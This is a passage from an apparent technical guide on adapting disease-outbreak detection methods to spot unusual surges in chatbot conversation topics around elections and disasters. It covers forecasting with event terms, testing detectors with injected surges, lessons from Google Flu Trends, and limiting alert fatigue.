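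The calendar terms don't solve this because a month term can raise the forecast for all of November but not for one Tuesday, and it averages election years with years that have no national election. Noufaily and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they simulated influenza seasons whose size and timing varied from year to year. RAMMIE raised many false alarms in that series, possibly because it was detecting the seasonal outbreaks.

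### Adding the event to the model

An operator can give the model the missing information through event terms, which change the forecast only at particular times. Salmon and colleagues illustrate this with German reports of campylobacter, a common gut infection. One term covers the last two weeks of the year and another the first two, because reporting changes around the holidays. A third covers ten weeks in 2011, when an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* led doctors to test for many gut infections. Campylobacter reports rose, although probably no more people than usual had it.

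For a chatbot topic, the model becomes

$$\log \mu_t = \log N_t + \theta + \beta t + \text{weekday} + \sum_k \gamma_k E_{k,t}$$

where $E_{k,t}$ is 1 when event $k$ applies and 0 when it doesn't. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ sets the size of the effect. A value of 2.3 multiplies the expected count by 10, and a value of 0.18 multiplies it by 1.2. Useful terms include:

- **Days until the vote.** A smooth curve can describe the campaign, with separate terms for Election Day and the few days afterward, when people ask about results.
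- **Registration deadlines.** These differ between states, so each state needs its own dates.
- **Polls closing.** With hourly data in local time, the model can expect questions about where to vote to fall and questions about who is winning to rise.
- **A storm's forecast landfall.** The term counts the hours until landfall and changes whenever forecasters update the track.

A storm may also miss. Suppose hurricane questions in a coastal region normally run at 20 per 10,000 and would reach 160 if the storm hit or 40 if it turned away. With a 30% chance of a hit, the average forecast is 76, which is wrong in both cases. An alert limit somewhat above 76 would produce a false alarm if the storm hit, and could hide a real problem if the storm turned away and the rate reached 75 instead of 40. It is better to prepare both forecasts and switch to the right one when the track becomes clear.

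Event terms also keep Farrington Flexible from down-weighting the last election as if it were an outbreak. Without them, a tenfold surge in a daily sample of 35,700 conversations would lie so far above the fit that Election Day would typically get less than a thousandth of the weight of an ordinary day. The forecast for the next election would then make almost no use of the only comparable day in the model's history.

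But a term for a single event has no predictive value by itself. Christmas comes every year, so a model can learn its effect from past years and apply it to the next. A model can estimate the 2011 term only from the ten weeks the term covers, so the estimate will include the effect of whatever happened in those weeks, including any real outbreak. An operator therefore has to set the size of an election term before the election, using evidence from elsewhere.

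Detailed models also take more work and computing. Salmon and colleagues suggest using theirs only for a few important series. An operator could likewise add event terms only for the dozen or so topics that an election is expected to affect.

### Measuring the excess on Election Day

Suppose the forecast for Election Day is 500 election conversations per 10,000, with an upper limit of 620. The table compares the exceedance scores from that forecast with those from a model that doesn't account for the election and forecasts 50, with an upper limit of 62.

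| Observed per 10,000 | X without the election term | X with the election term |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20.8 | −1.7 |
| 560 | 42.5 | 0.5 |
| 680 | 52.5 | 1.5 |

Without the election term, all three days are extreme. With it, 560 is high but unremarkable for Election Day, since (560 − 500) / (620 − 500) = 0.5, while 680 raises an alarm. The term also improves the ranking of topics. A rise in product recall questions that scores 1.8 would now appear above the election instead of far below it.

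A count of 300 is also worth investigating, although Farrington Flexible raises alarms only for high counts. Salmon and colleagues note that an unusually low count can reveal a fault in the data. On Election Day, it might mean that the labeler was missing questions about a new candidate or that part of the service was down.

The limit of 620 depends on the operator knowing the size of the surge quite precisely. Salmon and colleagues point out that the usual negative binomial limit leaves out uncertainty in the expected count. This matters little with years of data, but it matters more when the multiple of ten comes from one or two elections. If the operator is 95% sure that a normal Election Day brings between 7 and 14 times the usual share, the limit rises to about 780. An observed share of 680 then scores only 0.64 and raises no alarm.

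With a limit that wide, a change in what people ask is often easier to detect than a change in how many ask. At 500 per 10,000, a daily sample of 35,700 contains about 1,790 election conversations. Suppose 3% of them, or about 54, are normally about whether polling places are open, and a rumor doubles that number. Total election conversations rise only from 500 to 515 per 10,000, which gives a score of 0.13 even with the narrow limit. But the extra 54 conversations are more than seven times the random error in the count of polling-place conversations.

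The forecast also needs to cover the normal mix of questions, because on the evening of an election, questions about polling places give way to questions about results. Comparing each hour with the same hour of an earlier election would account for this. If there is no data from an earlier election, comparing states whose polls are open at the same time would at least show whether one of them is unusual.

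### Estimating a surge from few past events

A health agency can draw on dozens of past winters, but Claude was first available in a major election year in 2024, so the most obvious way to forecast 2026 was to look at that one election. An operator who applied the rough doubling that Anthropic reported that year to the October 2026 share of 0.51% would have forecast about 1% for Election Day. With a limit 24% above the forecast, as in the example, the actual share of over 5% would have scored about 17, even if nothing had gone wrong.

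Much of that error comes from the different scope of the 2024 figures. Anthropic could avoid this problem by using its own daily records, but records from 2024 can't show how a larger and different group of users will behave two years later. In October 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected the share of election questions to increase as the vote approached, but the direction of the change alone isn't enough to set a limit.

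Primaries provide more examples, since US states hold them from March to September and an operator with daily data can watch dozens of small elections before November. Aligning the data by days until each vote would show how early questions start, how sharply they peak and how soon they fade. The shape of the surge is likely to carry over to a general election better than its size. Free Systems notes that primaries generally attract only the most engaged citizens, so its estimate of a 20% rise in a state's monthly share is a poor guide to a day when far more people vote.

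Many of these state surges will involve only a handful of conversations. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) extends Farrington Flexible to monitor sick leave at many companies at once. Its model includes a random effect for each site, which lets sites differ but pulls a site's estimate toward the average when that site has little data. If the sites were states, a small state's forecast would come mostly from other states' data, while California's would come mostly from its own. The method works badly for a small state that differs from the rest, perhaps because everyone there votes by mail.

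Elections in other countries can show how users behave when a whole nation votes. In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude ahead of elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union, so a company operating worldwide may have several to choose from. But voters' questions differ between countries. A British voter in a general election chooses one candidate for Parliament, so has no need to ask about thirty local contests. In countries that register voters automatically, there may be no surge before a registration deadline. These elections are therefore more useful for forecasting the evening of the vote, when people everywhere want to know who won.

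#### Web searches as an early sign

Health models also use outside measurements that change before the number of cases does. Salmon and colleagues forecast campylobacter cases partly from humidity over the previous four weeks, and *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* mentions a version of Farrington Flexible that used temperature and humidity to detect dengue fever in Brazil. Web searches might similarly help forecast surges in questions to chatbots.

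Free Systems found that searches about the primaries rose before the vote, but the Claude data begin in April, so this doesn't show that searches rise before questions to Claude do. An operator can use its own records to check whether one day's searches improve the forecast of the next day's questions. If they do, it can add searches to the forecasting model.

Searches rise in response to problems as well as ordinary interest, so a forecast that uses them can hide a problem. Suppose the model raises its forecast by 41% whenever searches double. A rumor about closed polling places doubles searches and raises the share of election questions from 500 to 680. The forecast rises to about 705, which is above the actual share, so the excess disappears. Using only searches up to the previous evening avoids this on the day the rumor starts, but not on the next day if the rumor lasts. A second forecast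 that ignores searches would still show the excess.

#### Regions without the event

An operator can also estimate a coefficient for the forecast with the comparison that Free Systems used for the May primaries. Suppose a national scandal raises the share of election questions from 50 to 60 per 10,000 in states without a primary, while the share in a state with one rises from 50 to 90. That state would probably have reached 60 without the primary, so the primary multiplied its share by 1.5, not 1.8. The operator can use 1.5, a coefficient of about 0.41, to forecast the surge from the next state's primary.

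During an event, the same comparison can correct a forecast thrown off by something unrelated to the event. If a new model has raised the count of election questions by a fifth everywhere, the operator can raise the forecast for the affected state by a fifth too.

Comparing regions fails when the event also changes what people ask in the comparison regions. People in Georgia may ask about a hurricane in Florida because their parents live there, which makes the effect on Florida look smaller. On the day of a national election, every US state is affected, so none can serve as a comparison. Canadians use similar products in the same language, so Canadian data could reveal a fault in the labeler or the effect of a product launch. But many Canadians follow US elections, so subtracting the increase in their questions would remove part of the surge.

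### When the forecast hides a real problem

A forecast that is too low causes a false alarm, which an analyst can investigate and correct, but a forecast that is too high can hide a real shift, so nobody investigates. Suppose election questions would normally have made up 400 of every 10,000 on Election Day, but the operator forecast 500 with a limit of 620. If a court ruling that morning changes the voting rules and brings another 150 questions per 10,000, the share is 550 and the score is only 0.42. The election would look normal to the operator, even though more than a quarter of the election questions were about rules the model might not know.

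Past problems can also distort the forecast. If a rumor inflated the 2026 election surge and the operator used that surge to forecast 2028, a rumor of the same size would look normal in 2028. Down-weighting can't help once the forecast has a separate term for the election, because the estimate of that term already includes the rumor's effect. Analysts should therefore record what went wrong during each event and exclude the affected topics or hours when estimating the surge.

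Saving a dated copy of the forecast before the event taklittle effort and makes it harder for anyone to change the forecast unnoticed. On a day when every number is high, staff will be tempted to decide that the forecast was too low and raise it. The operator can also make a second, more cautious forecast for the topic, based on the smallest plausible surge. If the topic's observed share falls between the limits from the two forecasts, no alarm is needed, but the operator has good reason to look at the mix of questions.

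A surge can be harmful even if it was forecast correctly. Suppose an operator correctly predicts that a disaster will raise the number of users with signs of suicidal planning or intent by 10%. The exceedance score would be close to zero, yet all of those extra people would need a careful answer. For topics like this, the operator should keep an alarm on the raw count, with a limit that doesn't rise for expected events.

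### Events without a date

Nobody can forecast an earthquake or an attack weeks ahead, but an operator can prepare most of the work in advance and start it when an outside signal arrives. Public Health England did something similar with cold weather. England's cold-weather watch ran from November 1 to March 31 each year, and an emergency department bulletin from Public Health England (2015) showed the official alert level next to the trends for asthma, bronchitis and other conditions. Readers could see whether a change in breathing problems had coincided with a change in the alert level.

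For a chatbot, the signal could be an official disaster warning, an earthquake feed or a sudden rise in news reports about one event. A prepared template for a tsunami might work like this:

1. A warning center issues an alert for Hawaii. The system reads the area and time from the alert and begins hourly counts there, using a question that staff have already tested.
2. It takes the same hours of the previous weeks as the baseline and inland states as the comparison.
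3. It counts the most dangerous kinds of question separately, including whether the warning is still in force, the point on which Grok misled people in July 2025.
4. It stops a fixed time after the warning ends, unless someone extends it.

The tsunami template should lower the alarm threshold. Operators use an election forecast to suppress alarms about a surge they already understand, but few will have seen enough tsunamis to know what a normal surge looks like. An alarm is also more likely to be right during an official warning. If half of all serious warnings lead to a real surge, 94% of alarms during a warning are right for a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, compared with 31% over a whole year. With a looser threshold that gives 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, 83% of alarms during a warning would still be right.

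Outside sources such as ByteDance's news database miss rumors and small local events, so the ordinary detectors have to keep running everywhere. Some outside signals also aren't followed by a surge, as when authorities cancel a warning within minutes or a widely reported event raises few questions. Each of these adds only a few hours of extra counting, but the total would grow if the operator reacted to every minor storm, so each template needs a minimum severity.

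After each event, the operator can save the counts by hours since the warning, along with the severity and the size of the area. Three or four similar storms would give a first curve with wide limits. Collecting that many events may take many years for rare disasters such as tsunamis, and by then the chatbot and its users will have changed too much for the earliest curves to be much use.

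## Testing a detector before the event

Real events are too rare to show how well a detector works. A company with daily records since the start of 2024 has data on only two US national elections. Even if its detector would have caught both, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 100%.

Health researchers get around this by injecting an artificial outbreak of known size, shape and start date into a series of ordinary counts, then running the detector. They record whether it raised an alarm during the outbreak, how late the alarm came, and how many alarms it raised on days when they had added nothing. Then they move the outbreak and repeat the test, often hundreds of times.

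### Adding surges to ordinary data

The ordinary counts can be real or simulated. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* describes a test in which Reis and Mandl inserted 233 week-long outbreaks into emergency department records that contained no known outbreaks. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added 310 different outbreaks to daily counts from Seattle and the surrounding county.

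Real counts include oddities that nobody would think to simulate, but they may also contain real outbreaks that nobody noticed, so researchers would wrongly count an alarm during one of those as false. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* points out that researchers know exactly when each outbreak occurred in simulated data.

Jackson and colleagues compared six detectors at the same rate of one alert per 100 days, so that none could appear faster just because its threshold was low.

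A detector can also raise an alarm during an outbreak by chance. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* therefore ran each detector on two copies of the series, one with the artificial epidemic and one without, and counted an alarm as true only if it appeared just in the copy with the epidemic. It repeated this 51 times, starting the epidemic in a different week each time, because the same outbreak can be easier to detect in some seasons than in others.

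### The largest daily comparison

Noufaily and colleagues defined 16 types of series to represent the more than 12,000 daily series that Public Health England analyzed. The types ranged from rubella consultations, with fewer than ten a day, to calls about diarrhea, with more than 100. They differed in trend, season, weekly pattern and random variation. For each type, the researchers simulated 100 seven-year series and added one short outbreak to the last 49 weeks of each.

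The extra cases in each outbreak were spread over about three weeks, and their number averaged 2, 3, 5 or 10 times the standard deviation of the daily count when the outbreak began. In services open all week, the researchers doubled the outbreak cases that fell on weekends and doubled the whole count on public holidays. In services open only on weekdays, they raised outbreak cases on Mondays by 50%, set the count on holidays to zero and raised the count on the next working day by 50%.

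These outbreaks are small compared with the effect of an election. In a daily sample of 35,700 conversations, the count for voting has a standard deviation of about 13, so the largest outbreak would add about 130 conversations over three weeks. Election Day alone would add about 1,600. The results are therefore more relevant to a slowly spreading rumor than to an election.

The table gives each method's average specificity and what it implies for the roughly 322 days without an outbreak in each 49-week test. EARS-NB is a version of EARS that allows for extra variation in counts, and RAMMIE includes the trend term that Noufaily and colleagues added.

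| Method | Average specificity | Days with a false alarm, out of 322 |
|---|---|---|
| Farrington Flexible | 98.1% | 6 |
| EARS-NB | 96.9% | 10 |
| RAMMIE | 95.3% | 15 |
| C1 | 92.2% | 25 |
| C2 | 83.4% | 53 |
| C3 | 81.2% | 61 |

Noufaily and colleagues conclude that, among the methods with a specificity above 90%, Farrington Flexible had the highest sensitivity and specificity. RAMMIE was the most likely to detect an outbreak, and typically did so two to three days earlier. Farrington Flexible missed more outbreaks but had higher sensitivity because sensitivity counts days, and it raised alarms on more of the remaining days once it had detected an outbreak.

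This conclusion leaves out C1. Its specificity was also above 90%, but Noufaily and colleagues set it aside because its sensitivity and specificity were well below those of the top three. C1 and C2 were the quickest methods, although RAMMIE matched them except on the smallest outbreaks. An operator who cares most about speed and can tolerate 25 days of false alarms a year might reasonably keep C1.

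The comparison is also unfair to C1 and C2 as a chatbot operator would use them, because RAMMIE ran on daily counts while the other methods ran on seven-day moving totals. Consecutive totals share six of their seven days, so they are unusually alike. If the daily counts are independent, the variation among seven consecutive totals is only about 60% of their true variation, which makes the alarm threshold too low. C2's two-day gap gives the total more time to drift from its baseline, which probably explains why C2 raised twice as many false alarms as C1. On daily counts that follow a bell curve, both have a false-alarm rate of only about 1.5%.

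Some of RAMMIE's lead in detecting outbreaks may come from false alarms that happened to fall during an outbreak. If false alarms were independent, RAMMIE, with 95.3% specificity, would raise at least one in 64% of three-week periods with no outbreak, compared with 33% for Farrington Flexible. The true figures are probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster. Only paired runs with and without the outbreak could show how much of RAMMIE's lead was real.

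The positive predictive values are even less informative. All six methods scored above 97%, including C3 with its 61 days of false alarms, because, as the researchers acknowledge, they calculated the value per outbreak and every series contained one. An operator should calculate it per alarm.

A similar test in South Korea found a different method best. Yang, Park and colleagues (2018), in *A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting*, simulated 4,200 weekly series and compared EARS with a CUSUM and two forecasting methods. C3, which had the lowest specificity in the English study, had the best F1 score. The best CUSUM had a sensitivity of 77% but a positive predictive value of only 36%. The forecasting methods had a specificity above 98% and a sensitivity of about 30%. The results of the two studies differ partly because they used different data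 and compared different methods, with the Korean test leaving out RAMMIE and Farrington Flexible. The choice of measure also matters, and an operator who picks one after seeing the results can make almost any detector rank first.

### When a delay of days is too long

In a three-week influenza outbreak, a detector that is three days slower than another loses about a seventh of the time available to respond. On Election Day, the slower detector would miss the whole event. Even a perfect daily detector would catch a morning rumor about polling places only after the polls had closed.

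Hourly counts solve this but are much noisier. A daily sample of 35,700 conversations gives about 1,490 an hour. If 5% of them concern the election and 3% of those ask whether polling places are open, there would be about two such questions an hour. An alarm set at seven would go off by chance in just under 1% of hours, and in only 16% of hours if the rumor doubled the questions. With a sample ten times as large, about 22 questions would be expected each hour, and a doubling would raise the count by nearly five times the random error. At Clio's 2024 prices, labeling the larger sample would cost about $175 for the day.

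Checking every hour also creates 24 chances a day for a false alarm. At 95% specificity, the detector would raise more than one false alarm a day for each topic. To keep to one every 20 days, it would need a specificity of about 99.8% per hour. It therefore makes sense to reserve hourly detection for a short list of urgent questions, and to test it with surges that last hours.

### What happened to Google Flu Trends

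Google Flu Trends passed its early tests and then failed in use. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate from web searches what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness. Its estimates came out one to two weeks before the CDC's official figures. According to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013), Google compared 50 million common searches with CDC data from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. The model estimated the share of visits from the combined share of those 45 searches.

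The close match to past data was a poor guide to later performance. Olson and colleagues measured the match with R², the proportion of the variation in official figures that the estimates account for. Nationally, R² fell from 0.91 in the years Google used to build the model to 0.64 afterward. For New York, it fell from 0.89 to 0.03.

Google Flu Trends first failed seriously in spring 2009, when a new influenza virus, H1N1, reached the United States. Flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency visits in New York City, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that people searched less than expected for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Searches for complications had made up 42% of the model's search volume. "Swine flu" was a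 popular search, but the model didn't include it because searches for the term hadn't tracked influenza in earlier seasons.

Google released a revised model that September that used about 160 searches. In the first wave of the pandemic, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures, compared with 0.29 for the original. But Google had used data from that wave to build the revised model, so this wasn't an independent test. Cook and colleagues also left out the two weeks with the most media attention, which would be the most important weeks for an operator to include.

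The revised model later failed in the opposite direction. In mid-January 2013 it estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC reported 4.52%. By Olson and colleagues' measure, it also put the start of the season eight weeks too early. Yet R² for that season was 0.90, because an estimate that is consistently more than double the true value can still rise and fall with it. Correlation alone is therefore a poor test of a detector.

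Google blamed the extra flu searches in 2012–13 on heavy media coverage, which led worried people to search for flu, according to Copeland, Romano and colleagues in *Google Disease Trends*. The system had a filter for sudden jumps in searches, but Google had designed it for news spikes, which usually last three to seven days, and the extra searches lasted all season.

News coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011. Google had also changed its search engine, announcing in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional searches and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in illness. They fit the long run of overestimates better than the news coverage does, though the coverage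 may explain why the error was so large that winter. Outsiders couldn't settle the question because Google never published the full list of searches.

#### Later repairs

Copeland and colleagues report that refitting the old model to data through 2012 would have lowered the January estimate only to 8.21%. Elastic net, a method that gives each search its own weight and shrinks the weights of less useful searches, lowered it to 5.82%. Google announced a US model that would also use CDC figures as the season went on in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014). In 2015, Google ended the public website and offered the search data to research institutions instead (*The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015).

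Researchers outside Google found that regular correction with official figures worked well. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) describes a model that is continually retrained on the latest two years of data and clearly outperformed Google's. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Google's estimates using official and search figures from recent weeks, which cut the mean squared error by 44% in ordinary seasons and by 89% in 2012–13. They argue that critics judged the system too harshly, since Google meant it to supplement official surveillance. That defense is fair, but the search data still needed constant checking against a more reliable source.

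A chatbot operator has no equivalent of the CDC. The nearest substitute is for authorized staff to check sampled conversations every week and adjust the series before an error builds up for two years.

#### Running detectors on the estimates

Google Flu Trends estimated the level of illness but didn't raise alarms. *FluBreaks* added alarms, testing 24 variants of eight detectors on the weekly estimates for three US regions from 2003 to 2011. Two epidemiologists marked the real outbreaks in CDC data, and an alarm counted as early if it came in the two weeks before an outbreak began.

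Detectors based on the negative binomial distribution found 99% of outbreaks on average and gave an early alarm for 76%, but they raised alarms in 28% of ordinary weeks. Detectors that compared each week with the same season in earlier years raised alarms in only 3% of ordinary weeks, but they found only 64% of outbreaks and gave an early alarm for 22%.

These results may be too favorable. Olson and colleagues report that in September 2009 Google replaced its past estimates with ones from the revised model. If the *FluBreaks* data included the replacements, they left out the original estimates, which had missed the 2009 wave. The data also end before the worst overestimate. An alarm eight weeks before an outbreak actually began, as in 2012, would have counted as false.

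### A test for a chatbot

All of these comparisons use health data, so they don't show how the detectors would rank on chatbot conversations. ByteDance tested its event-matching system on real chatbot queries, but it measured whether individual matches were correct, not how soon an alarm would follow a surge. Operators need to run their own tests, starting with the events in their records.

#### Replaying past events

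A replay feeds old data to the detector one hour or day at a time, as if the event were happening now. The detector must use only what was available at that moment, including the topic list, the forecast and the labeling model in use. If an operator relabels conversations from January 2026 with a model trained after the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the replay may raise an alarm that the real system would not have raised.

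An operator should keep some events out of the replay until the detector's settings are final. For example, they could tune the detector on the spring primaries and test it on the summer ones. There may be only two or three disasters to replay, so for disasters most of the evidence has to come from injection.

#### Injecting surges by region and language

*An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection* tests detectors with simulated outbreaks, a method that adapts easily to a chatbot. The researchers picked a random zip code and its nearest neighbors, then added cases that increased each day, adding more in areas that usually had more cases. Small outbreaks covered up to ten zip codes, medium ones covered 10 to 20, and large ones covered the whole county. An operator could add simulated messages to counties or states in the same way, and limit some surges to Spanish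 or another language to see whether they are visible in the national total.

Adding numbers to the daily counts takes little effort, but it tests only the detector. To test the labeler and the privacy rules as well, the operator has to add artificial conversations at the start of the process. This would show, for instance, whether suppressing small counts hides a surge in one state. Artificial conversations are probably easier to label than real ones, so some should include misspellings, slang and a second topic.

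Each surge needs to be injected many times. If a detector catches 90 of 100 injected surges, its true detection rate is probably within about six percentage points of 90%. If it catches 18 of 20, the margin is about 13 points.

#### Decoys

The test should also include changes that ought not to raise an event alert. Product launches are the most important of these, because changes to Google's search engine may have distorted its flu estimates. An operator can replay weeks when a new model or feature came out and no major event occurred, then inject a surge into the same weeks to check that the launch doesn't hide it. Another useful test case is a long period of news interest in a topic without any new need for help, since Google's filter failed when interest lasted longer than a week.

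#### Fixing the pass marks

The operator should write down the pass marks before running any test. The ones below are only examples, because suitable values depend on traffic and on how many alerts staff can review.

| Test | What the operator adds | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | Nothing | At most one false alarm per topic in 100 days |
| National rumor | Questions about polling hours double | 95% detected within two hours |
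| Local disaster | Evacuation questions rise tenfold in one state | 90% detected within one hour |
| One language | Voting questions in Spanish triple | 90% detected within four hours |
| Product launch | A past launch, with and without a surge | No event alert without the surge; 80% of surges detected |

A faster detector sometimes catches fewer events, and the harm caused by a delay can help an operator choose between speed and detection rate. *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* compares detectors by the lives, years of healthy life and money at stake in a simulated anthrax attack. A chatbot operator can count wrong answers instead. Suppose a rumor leads to 1,000 wrong answers an hour for ten hours unless someone intervenes. One detector catches 90% of such rumors after two hours, and another catches 99% after six. If the operator could fix the answers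 immediately after an alarm, the first detector would allow an average of 2,800 wrong answers per rumor and the second 6,040. The faster detector is the better choice here, although it misses ten times as many rumors.

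## Keeping alerts few enough to be read

A detector that does well on one topic can still raise more alarms than people can read when it runs on every topic in every region. Two hundred topics in 60 regions make 12,000 daily series. Suppose real events affect ten of them on a given day, and the detector has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It will raise eight true alarms and about 120 false ones, so its positive predictive value will be about 6%. At 90% specificity, it would raise about 1,200 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

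England's syndromic surveillance service has operated at this scale, with about 12,000 series producing about 100 alarms a day. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* reports that only one alarm in a thousand required public health action. That is about one every ten days, so assuming ten real events a day may be generous.

Reviewing 128 alarms at ten minutes each takes 21 hours. An operator could hire three analysts to do it, but 94% of the alarms they read would be false. This could cause alert fatigue, in which people who receive many unhelpful alerts start to ignore or override them, including the important ones.

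### What hospital studies have measured

Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from software that warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously. Doctors override a warning when they prescribe the drugs anyway. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and put the average override rate at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

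A doctor may be right to override a drug interaction warning, for example because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of these warnings, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. On those figures, doctors wrongly dismiss about 14% of all warnings. But O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across studies. This range probably reflects differences in the warnings and in how researchers judged appropriateness, as well as differences among doctors.

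Harm to patients is mostly inferred, since only five of the 44 studies measured clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The warnings roughly doubled the odds that doctors changed a prescription but had no clear effect on the drug interactions themselves. The estimate was a 14% reduction in the odds of an interaction, and the data were compatible with anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. This evidence doesn't show that the warnings are useless or how many patients are harmed when doctors ignore them.

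Researchers also rarely measure fatigue itself. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. They propose looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A chatbot operator could measure this by occasionally adding a past event known to be real to the analysts' queue. If analysts caught nine in ten of these tests in June and six in ten in October, fatigue would be a likely explanation. The override rate alone couldn't show fatigue, because it also rises when the detector gets worse and analysts rightly dismiss more alarms.

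Asking staff whether they feel tired of alerts can mislead too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them.

### Repetition, workload and habit

More staff would help if alert fatigue comes from having too much to do, but if people get used to an alert, changing its appearance might help. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested such explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug warnings.

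Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. Clinicians generally did not grow used to new reminders either. Of six reminders that the researchers followed from launch, only one showed an early peak and then a decline, and it was for flu shots, which patients are more likely to have had already as the season goes on.

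The study was observational, and clinicians who receive many reminders may have patients for whom the reminders are less suitable. The number of annual visits is also a crude measure of how busy a clinician is at a given moment. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so clinicians may get used to alerts in some settings. The most useful finding for a chatbot operator is that clinicians who had overridden a drug warning once overrode 99.9% of its repeats, which suggests a simple remedy. If the number of questions about a wildfire stays high for five days, analysts should get one alert that the system updates, and a new one only if the questions change in number, place or kind.

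### Security operations centers

Companies that watch their networks for attacks have a problem closer to a chatbot operator's, because their analysts also sort through many automated alerts. In one large security center, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). Estimates of the share of false alarms vary greatly, partly because people count them differently. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research that puts the share near 99% and industry reports that put it at 40% to 45%.

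Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded security analysts switch off whole categories of alert, skim for the ones marked severe, and rely too heavily on the software's severity scores. Someone reviewing chatbot alerts in November might similarly mute every alert labeled "election" and miss a rumor about closed polling places. How often this leads to serious harm is uncertain, as it is in hospitals. *CORTEX* cites the breach of the retailer Target as a case of overlooked signals, but a single case can't show how often such failures happen. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI methods for screening alerts and found that only a few had tested the methods in real operations.

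### Sorting alerts into tiers

An operator can interrupt people for the most serious alarms and deliver the rest more quietly. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorts its prescription warnings into three levels:

| Level | Warnings | Prescriptions stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
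| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of all warnings but led to only 1.3% of the stopped prescriptions. The hospital could have dropped the reminders and lost little, unless some of the 517 prescriptions they stopped were dangerous. The table can't show that tiers make people respond better, because the hospital put the more serious problems in the higher tiers.

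*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports a trial with 9,887 patients that offers better evidence for showing fewer warnings. Intensive care doctors saw only the warnings that mattered most in their units, and the use of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12% to 14%. However, four of the nine units had no interaction warnings before the trial, so part of the benefit may have come from having any warnings at all.

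For a chatbot, the lowest tier could be a one-page daily digest of the less urgent alarms. A digest spares analysts interruptions, but it delays each alarm by up to a day, and judging by the hospital's reminders, people may not act on it. It should therefore hold only alarms that the operator can safely miss, such as a rise in questions comparing candidates. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* notes that randomized trials support only alerts that interrupt the doctor. It also describes an alert so hard to get past that patients waited dangerously long for treatment. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an alarm that automatically blocks answers about voting until someone reviews it, which could leave voters without help while the polls are open.

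### Controlling the proportion of false alarms

A fixed threshold of 1% produces about 120 false alarms from 12,000 series whether ten events are under way or none. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected proportion of false alarms among all the alarms raised, which they called the false discovery rate. Their method needs a p-value for each series, the probability that an ordinary day would produce a count at least as high as today's. It then takes four steps:

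1. Choose the proportion of false alarms to accept, $q$, for example 10%.
2. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the p-value at each rank $k$ with its own limit, $\frac{k}{m}q$.
4. Find the highest rank $k$ whose p-value is within its limit, and raise alarms for the $k$ series with the smallest p-values.

With 12,000 series and a $q$ of 10%, the start of the list might look like this, with p-values as chances in 100,000:

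| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.83 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.67 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.33 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 9.0 | 4.17 | No | No |

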